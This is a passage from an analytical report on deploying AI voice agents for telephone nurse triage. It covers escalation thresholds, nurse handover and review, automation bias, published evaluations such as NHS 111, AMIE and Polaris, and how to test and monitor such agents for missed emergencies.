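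The company that sells the agent is a poor choice to set the ratio, because a higher threshold makes its product appear to save more nursing time. The service's managers have a similar interest if they have promised to cut staff. A group of nurses, doctors, patients and local ambulance staff seems better placed, provided the service publishes the ratio and fixes it before anyone sees the agent's results.

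A group can choose a threshold by deciding how many well callers a nurse should speak to in order to find one more emergency. That is easier than saying how many times worse a missed heart attack is than a wasted ten minutes, which few people can do. In the 1,000-call example, a group that answers "up to 100" should choose the first setting, and one that answers "up to 500" should choose the second if it can pay for the nurses.

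### Targets from trauma care

Some developers borrow a target instead of working out their own. The American College of Surgeons recommends that trauma systems keep under-triage below 5% and over-triage below about 25–35%, according to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*. Patwardhan and colleagues found no agreed limit for remote triage of adults. They adopted 5% for urgent cases, partly based on the trauma figure, but their assistant missed that target.

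A missed-case rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* reports that Swedish hospitals using the older criteria failed to call the full trauma team for 50 severely injured patients. Those 50 were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients for whom the hospitals did not call the full team, which meets the target, but 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients.

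The first method would be far too lenient on a nurse line. An agent that never escalated anyone would miss 20 emergencies in 1,000 calls, but that is only 2% of the callers it didn't escalate, well below 5%. Patwardhan and colleagues divided by the number of urgent cases instead, which is much stricter and makes more sense.

The over-triage target fails in the opposite way. The Swedish study counts over-triage as a share of the patients for whom the hospital called the full team. By that measure, 91% of the escalations at the first setting are over-triage. To reduce that to 35% while finding 19 emergencies, the agent could raise only ten false alarms among 980 well callers, a specificity of 99%. An agent tuned to meet that target would almost certainly miss more emergencies.

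Under-triage also means something different in trauma care. *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* explains that researchers commonly count a patient as under-triaged if the injury score was above 15 and the hospital did not call the trauma team. That patient is already in hospital, where doctors can calculate the score after an examination, whereas a caller whom an agent under-triages may be alone at home. Trauma services also often miss their target for under-triage. A review cited in *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* found under-triage rates between 1% and 71.9% across 21 studies.

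Error rates from telephone triage are closer to the task but no easier to turn into a target. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded Danish calls. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of calls taken by nurses using decision software and 7.3% of calls taken by general practitioners. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites another study in which nurses underestimated the urgency of 19% of patients. That figure may be higher only because the study counted smaller errors.

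A service can avoid most of these difficulties by having one panel judge the agent and the service's own nurses on the same calls, without knowing who made which decision. It can then multiply each side's misses and false alarms by the weights it has already chosen and compare the totals. An agent that misses slightly more cases than the nurses would then not pass just by meeting a 5% target, nor would one that misses fewer fail for exceeding a limit meant for trauma care.

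## The transfer and the nurse's assessment

Escalation helps only if the caller reaches a nurse and the nurse makes a better decision than the agent would have. Some callers hang up while they wait, and some nurses find reasons to dismiss a correct warning.

### Getting a nurse on the line

During an immediate transfer, the agent should stay on the call until the nurse speaks. While waiting, it can explain why it is bringing in a nurse, ask any remaining questions and check every minute or so whether the patient's condition has changed. If the patient faints, the agent can still use the emergency exit. The agent can't do any of this after moving the caller to an ordinary telephone queue.

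A service also has to decide in advance what happens when no nurse picks up. The software could try a second nurse after, say, two minutes, and then a supervisor. If they are all busy, the agent should choose the more urgent disposition whenever it is in doubt. For example, the student who had eaten beetroot soup doesn't know whether there was blood in his vomit. A "yes" would send him to the emergency department, so if no nurse is free, the agent should send him there. Such trips will often be unnecessary, which is a good reason to employ enough nurses.

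NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) counts 613,700 abandoned calls in a year, about 3% of the total. The risk in those calls cannot be quantified because nobody knows what the callers needed, according to NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26*. Callers who hang up while waiting for a transfer have already given the agent some answers, so the service can ring them back in order of urgency.

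Under NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026), a caller's wait runs from when the call handler decides that they should speak to a clinician. For an immediate transfer, which the NHS calls a warm transfer, the wait ends when clinical triage begins. For a callback, it ends when the clinician first tries to ring, so an unanswered call can count as on time. Suppose a service owes 100 callbacks and its nurses ring 92 of the patients by the deadline, but 15 don't answer. The service can report 92%, above the national standard of 90%, although only 77 patients have spoken to a nurse. For callbacks, a service that uses an agent should measure the time until the conversation starts.

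A patient who misses a callback may have mistaken the nurse's number for a sales call, been in the shower or collapsed, and the nurse can't tell which. She should ring again within minutes, try any second number and send a text. If she still can't reach the patient, her next step should depend on the recorded answers. If the patient was getting worse, or the answer to an important red-flag question is still unknown, she should ask the emergency services to check the confirmed address. If every red-flag answer was a clear "no", a message listing the warning signs may be enough for the moment. The software should not close the call as "care at home" in either case, because nobody has made that decision.

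### The handover record

The nurse needs to know why the agent has called her, what the caller said and what the agent failed to find out. For the student, the record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Question about blood still unknown after one rewording |
| Caller's words | "It was red, but I'd had beetroot soup." |
| Clear answers | Alert, has not fainted, passed urine an hour ago, vomiting since last night |
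| Unknown answers | Blood or dark material in the vomit |
| Who answered | The patient |
| Location and number | Confirmed with the patient |
| Proposed disposition | Emergency department now if there was blood, otherwise care at home |

A nurse can read this in ten seconds and know what to ask first. Length matters because the caller is waiting while she reads. Vedadi and colleagues found that Google's history-taking system, g-AMIE, wrote much longer notes than clinicians did, and that doctors took slightly longer to review them. Many of the doctors' edits simply shortened the notes.

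Software should fill in most of the record by copying stored answers, because a language model can change them when it writes a summary. One g-AMIE note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Clinicians also make errors in their notes; Vedadi and colleagues report that the rate of made-up or incorrect details was 12.5% for g-AMIE, and 21% and 14.3% for two groups of clinicians working under the same conditions. Linking each entry to the matching moment in the recording would let the nurse check any entry she doubts.

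The record should also distinguish between questions the caller could not answer and questions the agent never asked, since both leave a blank. If the nurse can see that the caller could not answer a question, she or he knows that asking it again in the same words is unlikely to help.

### What the nurse asks again

The nurse should begin with the question that triggered the transfer. She should then repeat the life-threat questions, even if the agent has clear answers to them, because the patient may have deteriorated since the agent asked. She should also recheck any answer she is about to rely on for a less urgent disposition, preferably with the patient rather than the relative who rang. She can usually skip the other questions, because repeating the whole interview takes time and some callers withdraw a true answer when asked twice.

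Nurses in England's two-stage system do much more than this. If the health advisor's interview ends in a referral to a clinician, a clinician, typically a nurse, usually rings the patient back and triages them again from the start with different software. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) compared the two results for 98,946 calls between April 2019 and October 2020, in which the clinicians used a program called Odyssey. The clinician chose a less urgent level in 74% of calls, a more urgent one in 12% and the same one in 15%.

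The 12% is the best argument for repeating the interview. Of 11,263 calls that the first stage had placed at "within 24 hours", clinicians moved 9% up to "within 2 hours" or sooner. The odds of an upgrade were 2.7 times as high for chest pain as for abdominal pain, and 1.6 times as high for breathlessness. An upgrade doesn't prove that the first stage made a mistake, because some of these patients may have got worse before the clinician rang, and the two programs don't grade urgency in exactly the same way. Still, it would be reasonable for a nurse to repeat the whole interview for chest pain and breathlessness and to ask only a few questions about earache, which had the highest odds of a downgrade.

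### What the second stage gains and loses

NHS 111 is the closest large-scale precedent for an agent that follows a script and then hands over to a nurse. Clinicians or clinical advisers assessed 7.8 million of its calls in 2025/26, 45% of those triaged. Sexton and colleagues linked the 98,946 earlier calls to hospital records to see who went to an emergency department within 24 hours of the clinician's assessment.

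| | First stage | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, counting "within 6 hours" or sooner as urgent | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Specificity, counting "within 1 hour" or sooner as urgent | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Share of patients placed at "within 2 hours" or sooner who attended | 21% | 46% |

The clinicians were much better at recognising people who didn't need urgent care but worse at recognising those who did, as the results for the sickest patients show. When the patients reached hospital, staff rated 3,003 of them as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation.

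| Level on the telephone | First stage | After the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour or sooner | 1,577 (52.5%) | 698 (23.2%) |
| Within 2 hours | 889 | 957 |
| Within 4–6 hours | 378 | 853 |
| Less urgent | 159 | 493 |

(The clinician's level is missing for two patients.) The bottom row is worrying because about three times as many very sick patients had a level below "within 6 hours" after the clinician's assessment as after the first stage. Of these 493 patients, 202 were given self-care or no urgency, a category that also covers advice to contact a different service. The first stage had put only seven very sick patients in that category. Over a third of the 493 were children under five, and about half were admitted to hospital.

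A nurse who can downgrade calls therefore removes false alarms but also some true ones. Clinicians cut the number of calls at "within 2 hours" or sooner from 70,428 to 19,984, and the number of emergency department attenders among those calls fell from 14,616 to 9,188. This is a net removal of about eight callers who stayed away from the emergency department for each one who attended. About two thirds of those who attended went home without admission, and many of the downgraded callers still had a level of "within 6 hours", so the downgrades were less harmful than they would have been if every attender had been an emergency.

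#### How far the figures can be trusted

The study includes only callers who reached the second stage. Across NHS 111, the first stage sends about 24% of calls straight to emergency care and advises self-care in about 15%. Nearly all of those callers are missing from the study, so the 93.5% excludes both the clearest emergencies and most of the people an advisor might wrongly have left at home. It therefore can't be used as the sensitivity of NHS 111 as a whole, let alone of an agent.

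Whether patients went to hospital also depended partly on the advice they received. By the time they decided, they had heard the clinician's advice, which had replaced the advisor's. This probably inflates the clinicians' specificity. It should also inflate their sensitivity, so it can't explain why their sensitivity was lower.

The hospital ratings have weaknesses too. Different staff grade the same patient differently, and a child with a mild fever at six o'clock can be very ill by midnight. Many patients whom a clinician placed at a lower level were probably examined at an appointment and then sent to hospital, which is how the system should work. Much of the period also fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. These weaknesses make the direction of the result more convincing than its size.

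#### Which nurse takes the call

In both studies, the outcome depended heavily on who made the assessment. The clinicians in Sexton and colleagues' study all used the same software. After adjustment for symptoms, age, service and time of day, the odds of giving a low urgency level to a patient who was then admitted were about 16 times as high for clinicians near the top of the range as for those near the bottom. In an earlier analysis of the wider set of calls, the middle half of clinicians gave an urgent outcome in 38% to 70% of their calls.

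The odds of under-triage, judged by later admission, were also 71% higher between midnight and six in the morning than in the afternoon, and 66% higher in calls under five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Sexton and colleagues suggest that clinicians in very short calls may have left some of the software's questions unanswered. When they judged under-triage by the hospital's urgency rating instead, short calls were no worse, so the link is uncertain. It still deserves attention because a main selling point of an agent is that it shortens the nurse's call.

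Forbidding nurses to downgrade would lose most of what they contribute. If the service always kept the more urgent of the two results, specificity at "within 1 hour" could not rise above the first stage's 65.4%. A narrower rule would have a second clinician review very large downgrades. In the 2023 study, this would have meant reviewing the 6,238 calls, about 6% of the total, that nurses downgraded from "within 1 hour" to self-care or no urgency. Nobody has tested how many of the missed patients this would find.

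### Every case, escalated cases or a sample

A service can have nurses review every case, only the cases that the agent escalates, or a sample of those it does not escalate. The law may rule out some of these arrangements, and they differ in which mistakes they allow nurses to catch.

#### Every case

TriageLogic (2026), an American nurse-triage company, says that its automated intake product sends urgent concerns to a nurse at once and that a nurse reviews and finalises every case. It also says that more than 65% of patients in early deployments, including one at a children's hospital, completed their request through the automated intake. The press release containing these claims gives no figures on errors. Safety depends on whether the nurse sees the case before the patient acts on any advice. If the nurse reads it an hour after the software has recommended home care, the patient may already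 have followed that recommendation.

Other companies involve the clinician at a different stage. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, where a clinician reads the history taken by a chatbot and then deals with the patient. Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, is much more closely supervised. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation, and high-risk conversations are excluded from the start. Review within 15 minutes may suit messages about a rash, but not a live triage call.

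The g-AMIE study is the most detailed test of a clinician signing off every case. Each scenario came with ten red flags to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% for early-career doctors and 51.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in taking a history without giving advice. The lists were also deliberately broad, so a good clinician would not be expected to cover everything. But g-AMIE still didn't ask about over a third of the red flags, and a reviewer reading a tidy note may not notice the omissions.

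Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. They approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. But independent raters judged that the doctors' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. The raters also thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

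Vedadi and colleagues point out that the two sets of doctors may have had different purposes, since many edits added warnings or tidied the note. In interviews, the reviewing doctors complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly or escalate care. A triage nurse needs to be able to do both, at a minimum. Review took about 60% as long as doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. If the same ratio held for a ten-minute nurse call, signing off each case would take six minutes and save four.

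#### Escalated cases only

This is roughly how NHS 111 works, and its standards show that clinicians are mainly there to catch callers sent to more urgent care than they need. NHS England (2021) wanted clinicians to check at least half of the calls first assigned a less urgent ambulance (categories 3 and 4), and half of those first sent to an emergency department. From April 2026, a clinician should intervene in 95% of the ambulance cases. None of the six current indicators covers a similar check on callers whom the first stage advised to look after themselves.

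The 2021 list included a target for at least 15% of callers to end up with self-care advice after speaking to a clinician. The current list no longer includes that target, but the share is still close to 15%, at 14.4% in NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026).

Having nurses check only the urgent cases makes sense when the first stage is as cautious as NHS Pathways, but it would be a poor fit for an agent whose worst mistake is to accept a false "no". In the 1,000-call example, at the first setting, the agent escalates 19 of 20 emergencies and keeps 785 calls, including the remaining emergency, which a nurse who sees only escalated cases would miss.

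#### A sample of the rest

Reviewing 5% of the calls the agent did not transfer would give a caller whose emergency it missed only a 5% chance of being found, so a sample is almost useless for catching individual errors. Its purpose is to measure the agent's performance, and even that requires a large sample. If one untransferred call in 785 is a missed emergency, a service needs to review about 2,350 such calls to have a 95% chance of including at least one missed emergency.

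Reading the record won't be enough either, because it can't show that an answer was false, like the daughter's "no" about her father's faint. Someone has to ring a sample of these patients a day or two later, or look for them in hospital records. The service can take more of its sample from callers just below the threshold, where misses should be more common, but it also needs some from the group rated safest, where a badly miscalibrated agent's errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

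The three arrangements work best together. While the agent is new, nurses can take escalated calls live and approve every home-care disposition before the caller hears it. Once follow-up has shown how often the agent is wrong, the service can move to reviewing only a sample. It should return to full review whenever the language model changes.

### When the nurse trusts the agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military suggesting that people skip this check more often when they already have a lot to think about. A triage nurse with a frightened caller on the line and six more waiting is in that position.

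Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). The participants assessed ten historical cases to identify which patients were heading for an emergency. They used three AI tools, which combined recommendations and explanations in different ways. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, performance improved by 50% to 60% when the predictions were more accurate, and fell sharply when they were wrong. This happened with all three tools. The study included too few licensed nurses to show much about whether long experience protects against bad advice.

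Explaining the advice doesn't seem to fix the problem reliably. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. A fluent paragraph on why the father can safely stay at home could easily make a nurse less likely to ask about the faint.

#### Hiding the proposal

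As a precaution, the nurse could reach her own disposition before she sees the agent's, but there is little evidence that this helps. *AI Consilium* also reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion first or second. Either order can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't show which one protects better against a wrong proposal.

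A pathology experiment suggests that forming a view first only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important cut-off. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so on balance the advice did harm. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so experts must have followed the AI more often than that when it was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger.

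Hiding the disposition from the nurse also leaves the rest of the record visible, including any errors. If the agent has wrongly recorded "no fainting", she starts with false information whether or not she can see the disposition "care at home". She is better protected if she speaks to the patient herself.

Even so, it is useful to hide the agent's proposal until the nurse has entered her own disposition, because her agreement is weak evidence that the proposal was right if she has already seen it. Hiding it gives the service an independent comparison on every escalated call. When the two dispositions differ by several levels, the software can ask her to explain or bring in a colleague. The trigger and the unknown answers should stay visible from the start, because knowing about a symptom such as blue lips matters more than keeping her judgement independent.

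#### Trusting it too little, and losing practice

English clinicians show no sign of deferring to the first stage. They downgraded 92% of the calls it had rated "within 1 hour". Most of those downgrades were probably right, but the more false alarms a nurse overrules, the more likely she is to dismiss a real one. She could therefore trust the agent too much when it proposes home care and too little when it raises an alarm, so a service should count these two kinds of mistake separately.

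Loss of skill is harder to judge. The experiments above looked at individual decisions, and none followed nurses who had worked beside an agent for a year, but the concern is plausible. If the agent handles the easy calls, a new nurse rarely hears from a caller with an ordinary stomach bug and has less to compare the dangerous cases with. An experienced nurse who always receives a finished record gets less practice at drawing out a history. A service could send one call in twenty, chosen at random, directly to a nurse for the whole interview. This would keep nurses in practice in case the agent breaks down, and it would show what they find when no software has questioned the caller first.

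## What studies with real patients have found

Few researchers have followed real patients through automated triage and checked whether it sent them to the right place. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies from 2015 onwards. They found three that qualified among more than 1,400 records, and a fourth by searching citations. Any kind of software was eligible, but all four tools follow fixed rules or decision trees and patients used them on a screen, so none of the studies tested a voice agent or a large language model.

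| Country and tool | Patients | Compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, online symptom checker | 877 | A nurse's triage | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canada, symptom checker on a tablet | 581 | A physician's triage | 2% | 27% of the 281 seen in emergency departments |
| United States, Covid-19 self-triage | 950, in 1,129 sessions | Emergency department visits within 48 hours | 2 of 16 who attended | Not reported |
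| Netherlands, smartphone app | 126 | A telephone nurse's advice | 11% | 8% |

Much of the spread comes from how the researchers counted. The Canadian team counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, while the Finnish 17.2% includes every patient whom the tool placed below the nurse's level. The Finnish team also reported that 97.6% of its triage was safe, but it counted as unsafe only the 21 patients whom the nurse considered urgent and the tool did not. Counting all 151 under-triaged patients as unsafe would lower the figure to 82.8%.

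Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies, with 1,303 patients, and estimated the proportion of safe triage at 0.908 (95% confidence interval 0.319 to 0.995). The average tool could therefore be triaging anywhere from about a third of patients safely to nearly all of them. The interval is wide because the three results (97.6%, 85% and 81%) differ by far more than chance would explain, and because three studies are too few to estimate reliably how much tools vary. To allow for the small number of studies, the method multiplies the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. Recruiting more patients to the same three studies would hardly narrow the interval.

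The estimate averages over three definitions of "safe", so no service could use it to predict how its own tool will perform, even if the interval were narrow. The reviewers call the estimate exploratory. They also recalculated under-triage using one definition for all three studies, which was roughly that the tool advised self-care when the clinician wanted a professional involved. That gave a rate of 5.9%, with an interval from 0.8% to 32.6%.

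None of the four studies assessed adverse events, so it is only mildly reassuring that none reported a serious one. None checked whether triage was less accurate for some groups of patients. Three recorded age and sex and could have checked this, though 126 patients are too few to divide into many groups. No study recorded the patients' language.

### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

The study by Brodeur and colleagues (March 2026) tested something closer to the kind of agent that a nurse line might use, because its language model, AMIE, questioned people with new symptoms. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston. AMIE took a history and suggested diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight.

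The physician had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the chatbot caused significant distress, if there was a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. No physician stopped a conversation, but physicians spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

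None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is a good result for taking histories but almost no evidence of how AMIE handles emergencies. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to send real patients there safely has not been studied.

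The study can't show what would have happened without the physicians either. They spoke to each patient after the chat and corrected any mistakes, so an error that might have hurt someone at home was unlikely to do so in the study. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long, so each model handled only 50 of the 100 conversations.

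Of the 114 people who started the AMIE study, two had to leave because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental-health problem that the appointment record did not mention. An agent that chose its protocol from the recorded reason for the call would have started both on the wrong questions. AMIE's confidence also rose as conversations went on, whether or not its diagnoses were right, which is another reason not to let high confidence cancel an escalation. In 16 of 60 surveys, the clinician who saw the patient had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary.

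Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients, and they had to speak English as their primary language and have a laptop or desktop computer. Their task was easier than that of someone phoning a nurse line while too ill or injured to stand.

Researchers can also help an agent without meaning to. *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* describes a study in which a nurse read the model's questions aloud to patients with dizziness and typed in their replies, leaving out filler words and self-corrections. This is reasonable for testing diagnosis, but a triage agent has to interpret answers like "no, well, yes, a bit" without a nurse tidying them first.

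### Voice agents already in use

Dora, which telephones patients after cataract surgery, has the best published evidence of any deployed voice agent. Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians' time* reports that nine UK hospital trusts have used it. In the peer-reviewed study *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, Dora completed 195 of 202 calls without help. It would have discharged four patients whom the supervising ophthalmologist would not have, but none needed further review when clinicians called them back. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, argues that such results justify more clinical evaluation but not replacing follow-up visits everywhere.

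Hippocratic AI, the American company behind the Polaris voice agents, has run a far larger evaluation. Its preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, describes more than 307,000 calls that 6,234 nurses and doctors evaluated. Despite the title, the callers were clinicians testing the agent, not patients. The agent's job was patient education, follow-up and administration, not diagnosis. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in Polaris 3.

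The company's later account, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, reports 99.90% for Polaris 4 and 81.16% for human clinicians on equivalent tasks. It also reports 93.23% for Polaris 1, compared with 96.79% in the preprint. A change in the counting rules might explain the difference, but buyers should ask why the figures differ.

These percentages come from reviewers who hear or read a call, judge whether the agent's advice was right, and grade how much harm a wrong answer could have done. This is a sensible way to find bad advice about medicines. It would miss the problem in the case of the daughter who slept through her father's faint, because the agent's advice would have been correct for the answers she gave.

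The same problem makes it hard to interpret the fall in Polaris's escalations, from 3.4% of calls in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company attributes this to better specialist models that make fewer unnecessary transfers, and its own escalation error rate also fell. The company may be right, but escalations would also fall if the agent had started to miss sick patients. Only following up the patients it did not escalate would show which explanation is correct.

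Company announcements contain stronger claims than the papers. Hippocratic AI (2026) claims "0.00% severe harm events" and more than 180 million patient interactions. An interaction seems to be much smaller than a call, since the company's paper reports over 115 million interactions but only "more than 10 million" calls. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* says over 200 million live interactions confirm the results of simulated testing. Confirming those results for triage would require knowing what happened to the patients afterwards.

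WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used the company's agent for nearly two million conversations in 13 months. The agent came to handle more than half of the primary care appointments that patients booked by telephone, and fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. These results are impressive for a call centre, but they concern bookings, reminders and satisfaction, and patients can be satisfied with an agent even when it has missed an emergency such as a heart attack.

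### Online triage in English general practice

Independent evidence is more likely to come from English general practices, some of which use PATCHS, an online system for patients to send requests to their practice. Its AI Triage feature analyses what patients write, flags urgent and emergency requests to staff, and can direct patients to an emergency department.

ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) registers a randomised study of at least 40 practices. Half get the AI triage feature immediately, and the other half get it a year later. The researchers expect at least 2,928 urgent or emergency requests and will measure how many the practices deal with late. The study was due to end in April 2026, and its registry entry contains no results. Fewer delays would matter to patients, but practice staff decide which requests count as urgent, and staff with the feature can see its flags,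 so the flags could influence which requests are counted. Practices assigned to wait can also ask for the feature early, which would make any benefit look smaller.

Before this evidence was available, the company that makes PATCHS was already satisfied with the feature's safety and planned to offer it to the remaining practices "imminently", according to the University of Manchester's *'AI Triage Impact' Statistical Analysis Plan* (2024). Alamoudi and colleagues report that the NHS also announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety.

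The University of Oxford and RAND Europe are evaluating AI triage at first contact with the NHS and expect to finish by the end of January 2027. In their protocol, Shaw and colleagues describe the evidence from primary care as limited, and RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* says little is known about what works well and for whom. The team will interview patients and staff, hold workshops, and draw up a framework that local services can use for evaluation and monitoring. The framework should help services decide what to measure, but the study's design is unlikely to show how often AI triage misses emergencies.

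### Why "no missed emergencies" needs a denominator

Suppose a company says that its agent has never missed an emergency, as Infinitus says of its monitor. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a clean record over *n* emergencies is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *m* the logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m*.

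Emergencies are rare, so a study needs many calls to include a large number (*n*) of them. ClearTriage's *Top telephone triage dispositions 2024* covers 3.5 million calls handled with the company's triage software, and 1.5% of them had the disposition "Call EMS 911 Now". The last column below uses that share.

| Emergencies, none missed | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
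| 10 | 26% | About 670 |
| 100 | 3% | About 6,700 |
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The Canadian symptom checker in the review identified all ten emergencies in its test, a sensitivity of 100%, but with only ten cases, it could still miss a quarter of emergencies in practice. To exclude a miss rate above 1%, a service needs to be tested on 300 emergencies without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. For AMIE, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on how often a physician would stop a similar conversation. It gives no bound on missed emergencies, because the study had no known emergencies.

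The count of emergencies also has to include those among callers the agent left at home, or the sensitivity will always be 100%. Some callers whom nurses referred to an ambulance will have had nothing serious, so 20,000 calls may yield fewer than 300 real emergencies.

Even 300 emergencies may include too few cases of some conditions. If 290 were chest pain and stroke and two were tears in the aorta, the service has learned almost nothing about how often the agent misses aortic tears. A miss rate also means little without the false-alarm rate.

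### Testing in stages

A service has to test an agent before letting it talk to 20,000 callers. It can do this in stages, each of which exposes patients to slightly more risk than the one before.

Testing starts with written cases because they are cheap and put no patients at risk. They are also the only practical way to test many cases of rare illnesses, since a doctor can write 50 different cases of a torn aorta in a week. People who did not build the agent should write them. ALLMTS, for example, did much worse on cases from outside its developers' own set. A good score shows that the agent can apply the protocol once it has the facts.

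Simulated callers test whether an agent can get the facts. An actor can mention fainting only when asked, answer a different question, or talk over the agent. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026), 22 Norwegian nurses took calls from actors about 15 cases, then took the same cases five months later with software that suggested questions. The software was not an agent, but the same method can find faults in one. Across 320 pairs of calls, the average score for medical quality rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, but the nurses got worse at collecting the patient's location and at making sure that the caller could understand and follow the advice.

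The average did not reveal a fault that could send an ambulance to the wrong street. The researchers had also trained the software on the 15 test cases, so the improvement might be smaller with new cases. Services should therefore keep their test cases away from the developers.

In the next stage, silent running, nurses take calls as usual while the agent processes the same conversations and records a disposition that nobody sees until later. The service can then compare the agent's disposition with the nurse's and with what happened to the patient, over thousands of real calls. The Manchester researchers plan something similar for an updated version of PATCHS. Veeva's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* describes a plan to test it on data from practices that have AI triage switched off before giving it to practices that use the feature. Find Trial's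 *Making AI triage more accurate for patients contacting their GP* lists a planned enrolment of 226,821.

Silent running makes an agent look better than it is in one respect, because the agent gets the answers to a nurse's questions. If the nurse hears the patient wheeze and asks about it, the agent receives information it might never have found itself. This matters less for PATCHS, where the patient writes the request anyway, than for a telephone agent whose main job is asking questions.

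The agent eventually has to talk to real callers, at first with a nurse listening who can take over. The service should write its stop criteria in advance, as the Boston team did, and add one for a red flag the agent misses. The software should store the agent's intended disposition before the nurse speaks. Otherwise, a call the nurse corrected will be recorded as a success. Unlike the Boston study, this stage must include callers who have not been screened for emergencies.

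A limited release can start with a few presenting complaints, at hours when nurses are free. The most informative design assigns callers at random to the agent or a nurse, then links both groups to records of emergency visits, admissions and deaths over the following week. Without a comparison group, a service that finds three deaths among 5,000 callers can't tell whether the agent did badly or the callers were simply ill. Sexton and colleagues linked NHS 111 calls to hospital records but did not assign callers at random.

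### What to watch after release

Counting missed emergencies is a slow way to detect a fault in a triage agent. Suppose a service takes 1,000 calls a week, 20 of them emergencies, and its agent misses an average of one emergency a week. If a fault doubles the miss rate, the service should expect eight misses over the next four weeks instead of four. If it investigates whenever it finds eight or more misses in four weeks, it has only about a 55% chance of noticing the fault in that time. It also has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in any four weeks when nothing has changed. These figures assume that the service finds every miss.

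A service should therefore keep auditing a sample of the calls that the agent did not escalate, but it also needs measures that show problems sooner. The escalation rate is the easiest to track. A sudden fall deserves as much attention as a sudden rise, even though it lowers spending on nurses.

A nurse line should count abandoned interviews separately, because a caller who hangs up has no disposition and is left out of the accuracy figures. At WellSpan, only 30.8% of the 1,627 people who opted in to calls from the agent about preparing for a colonoscopy completed a full conversation. A nurse line should also record the question at which each caller left, and check whether those who left went to hospital more often than those who finished. If many hang up at the same question, its wording may be the problem.

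Repeat contacts can reveal advice that was wrong, unclear or impossible to follow. The count should include ambulance calls and emergency department visits, since a caller who no longer trusts the agent may not call it again. Some patients get worse whatever the advice, so the rate should be compared with that of similar callers whom nurses handled.

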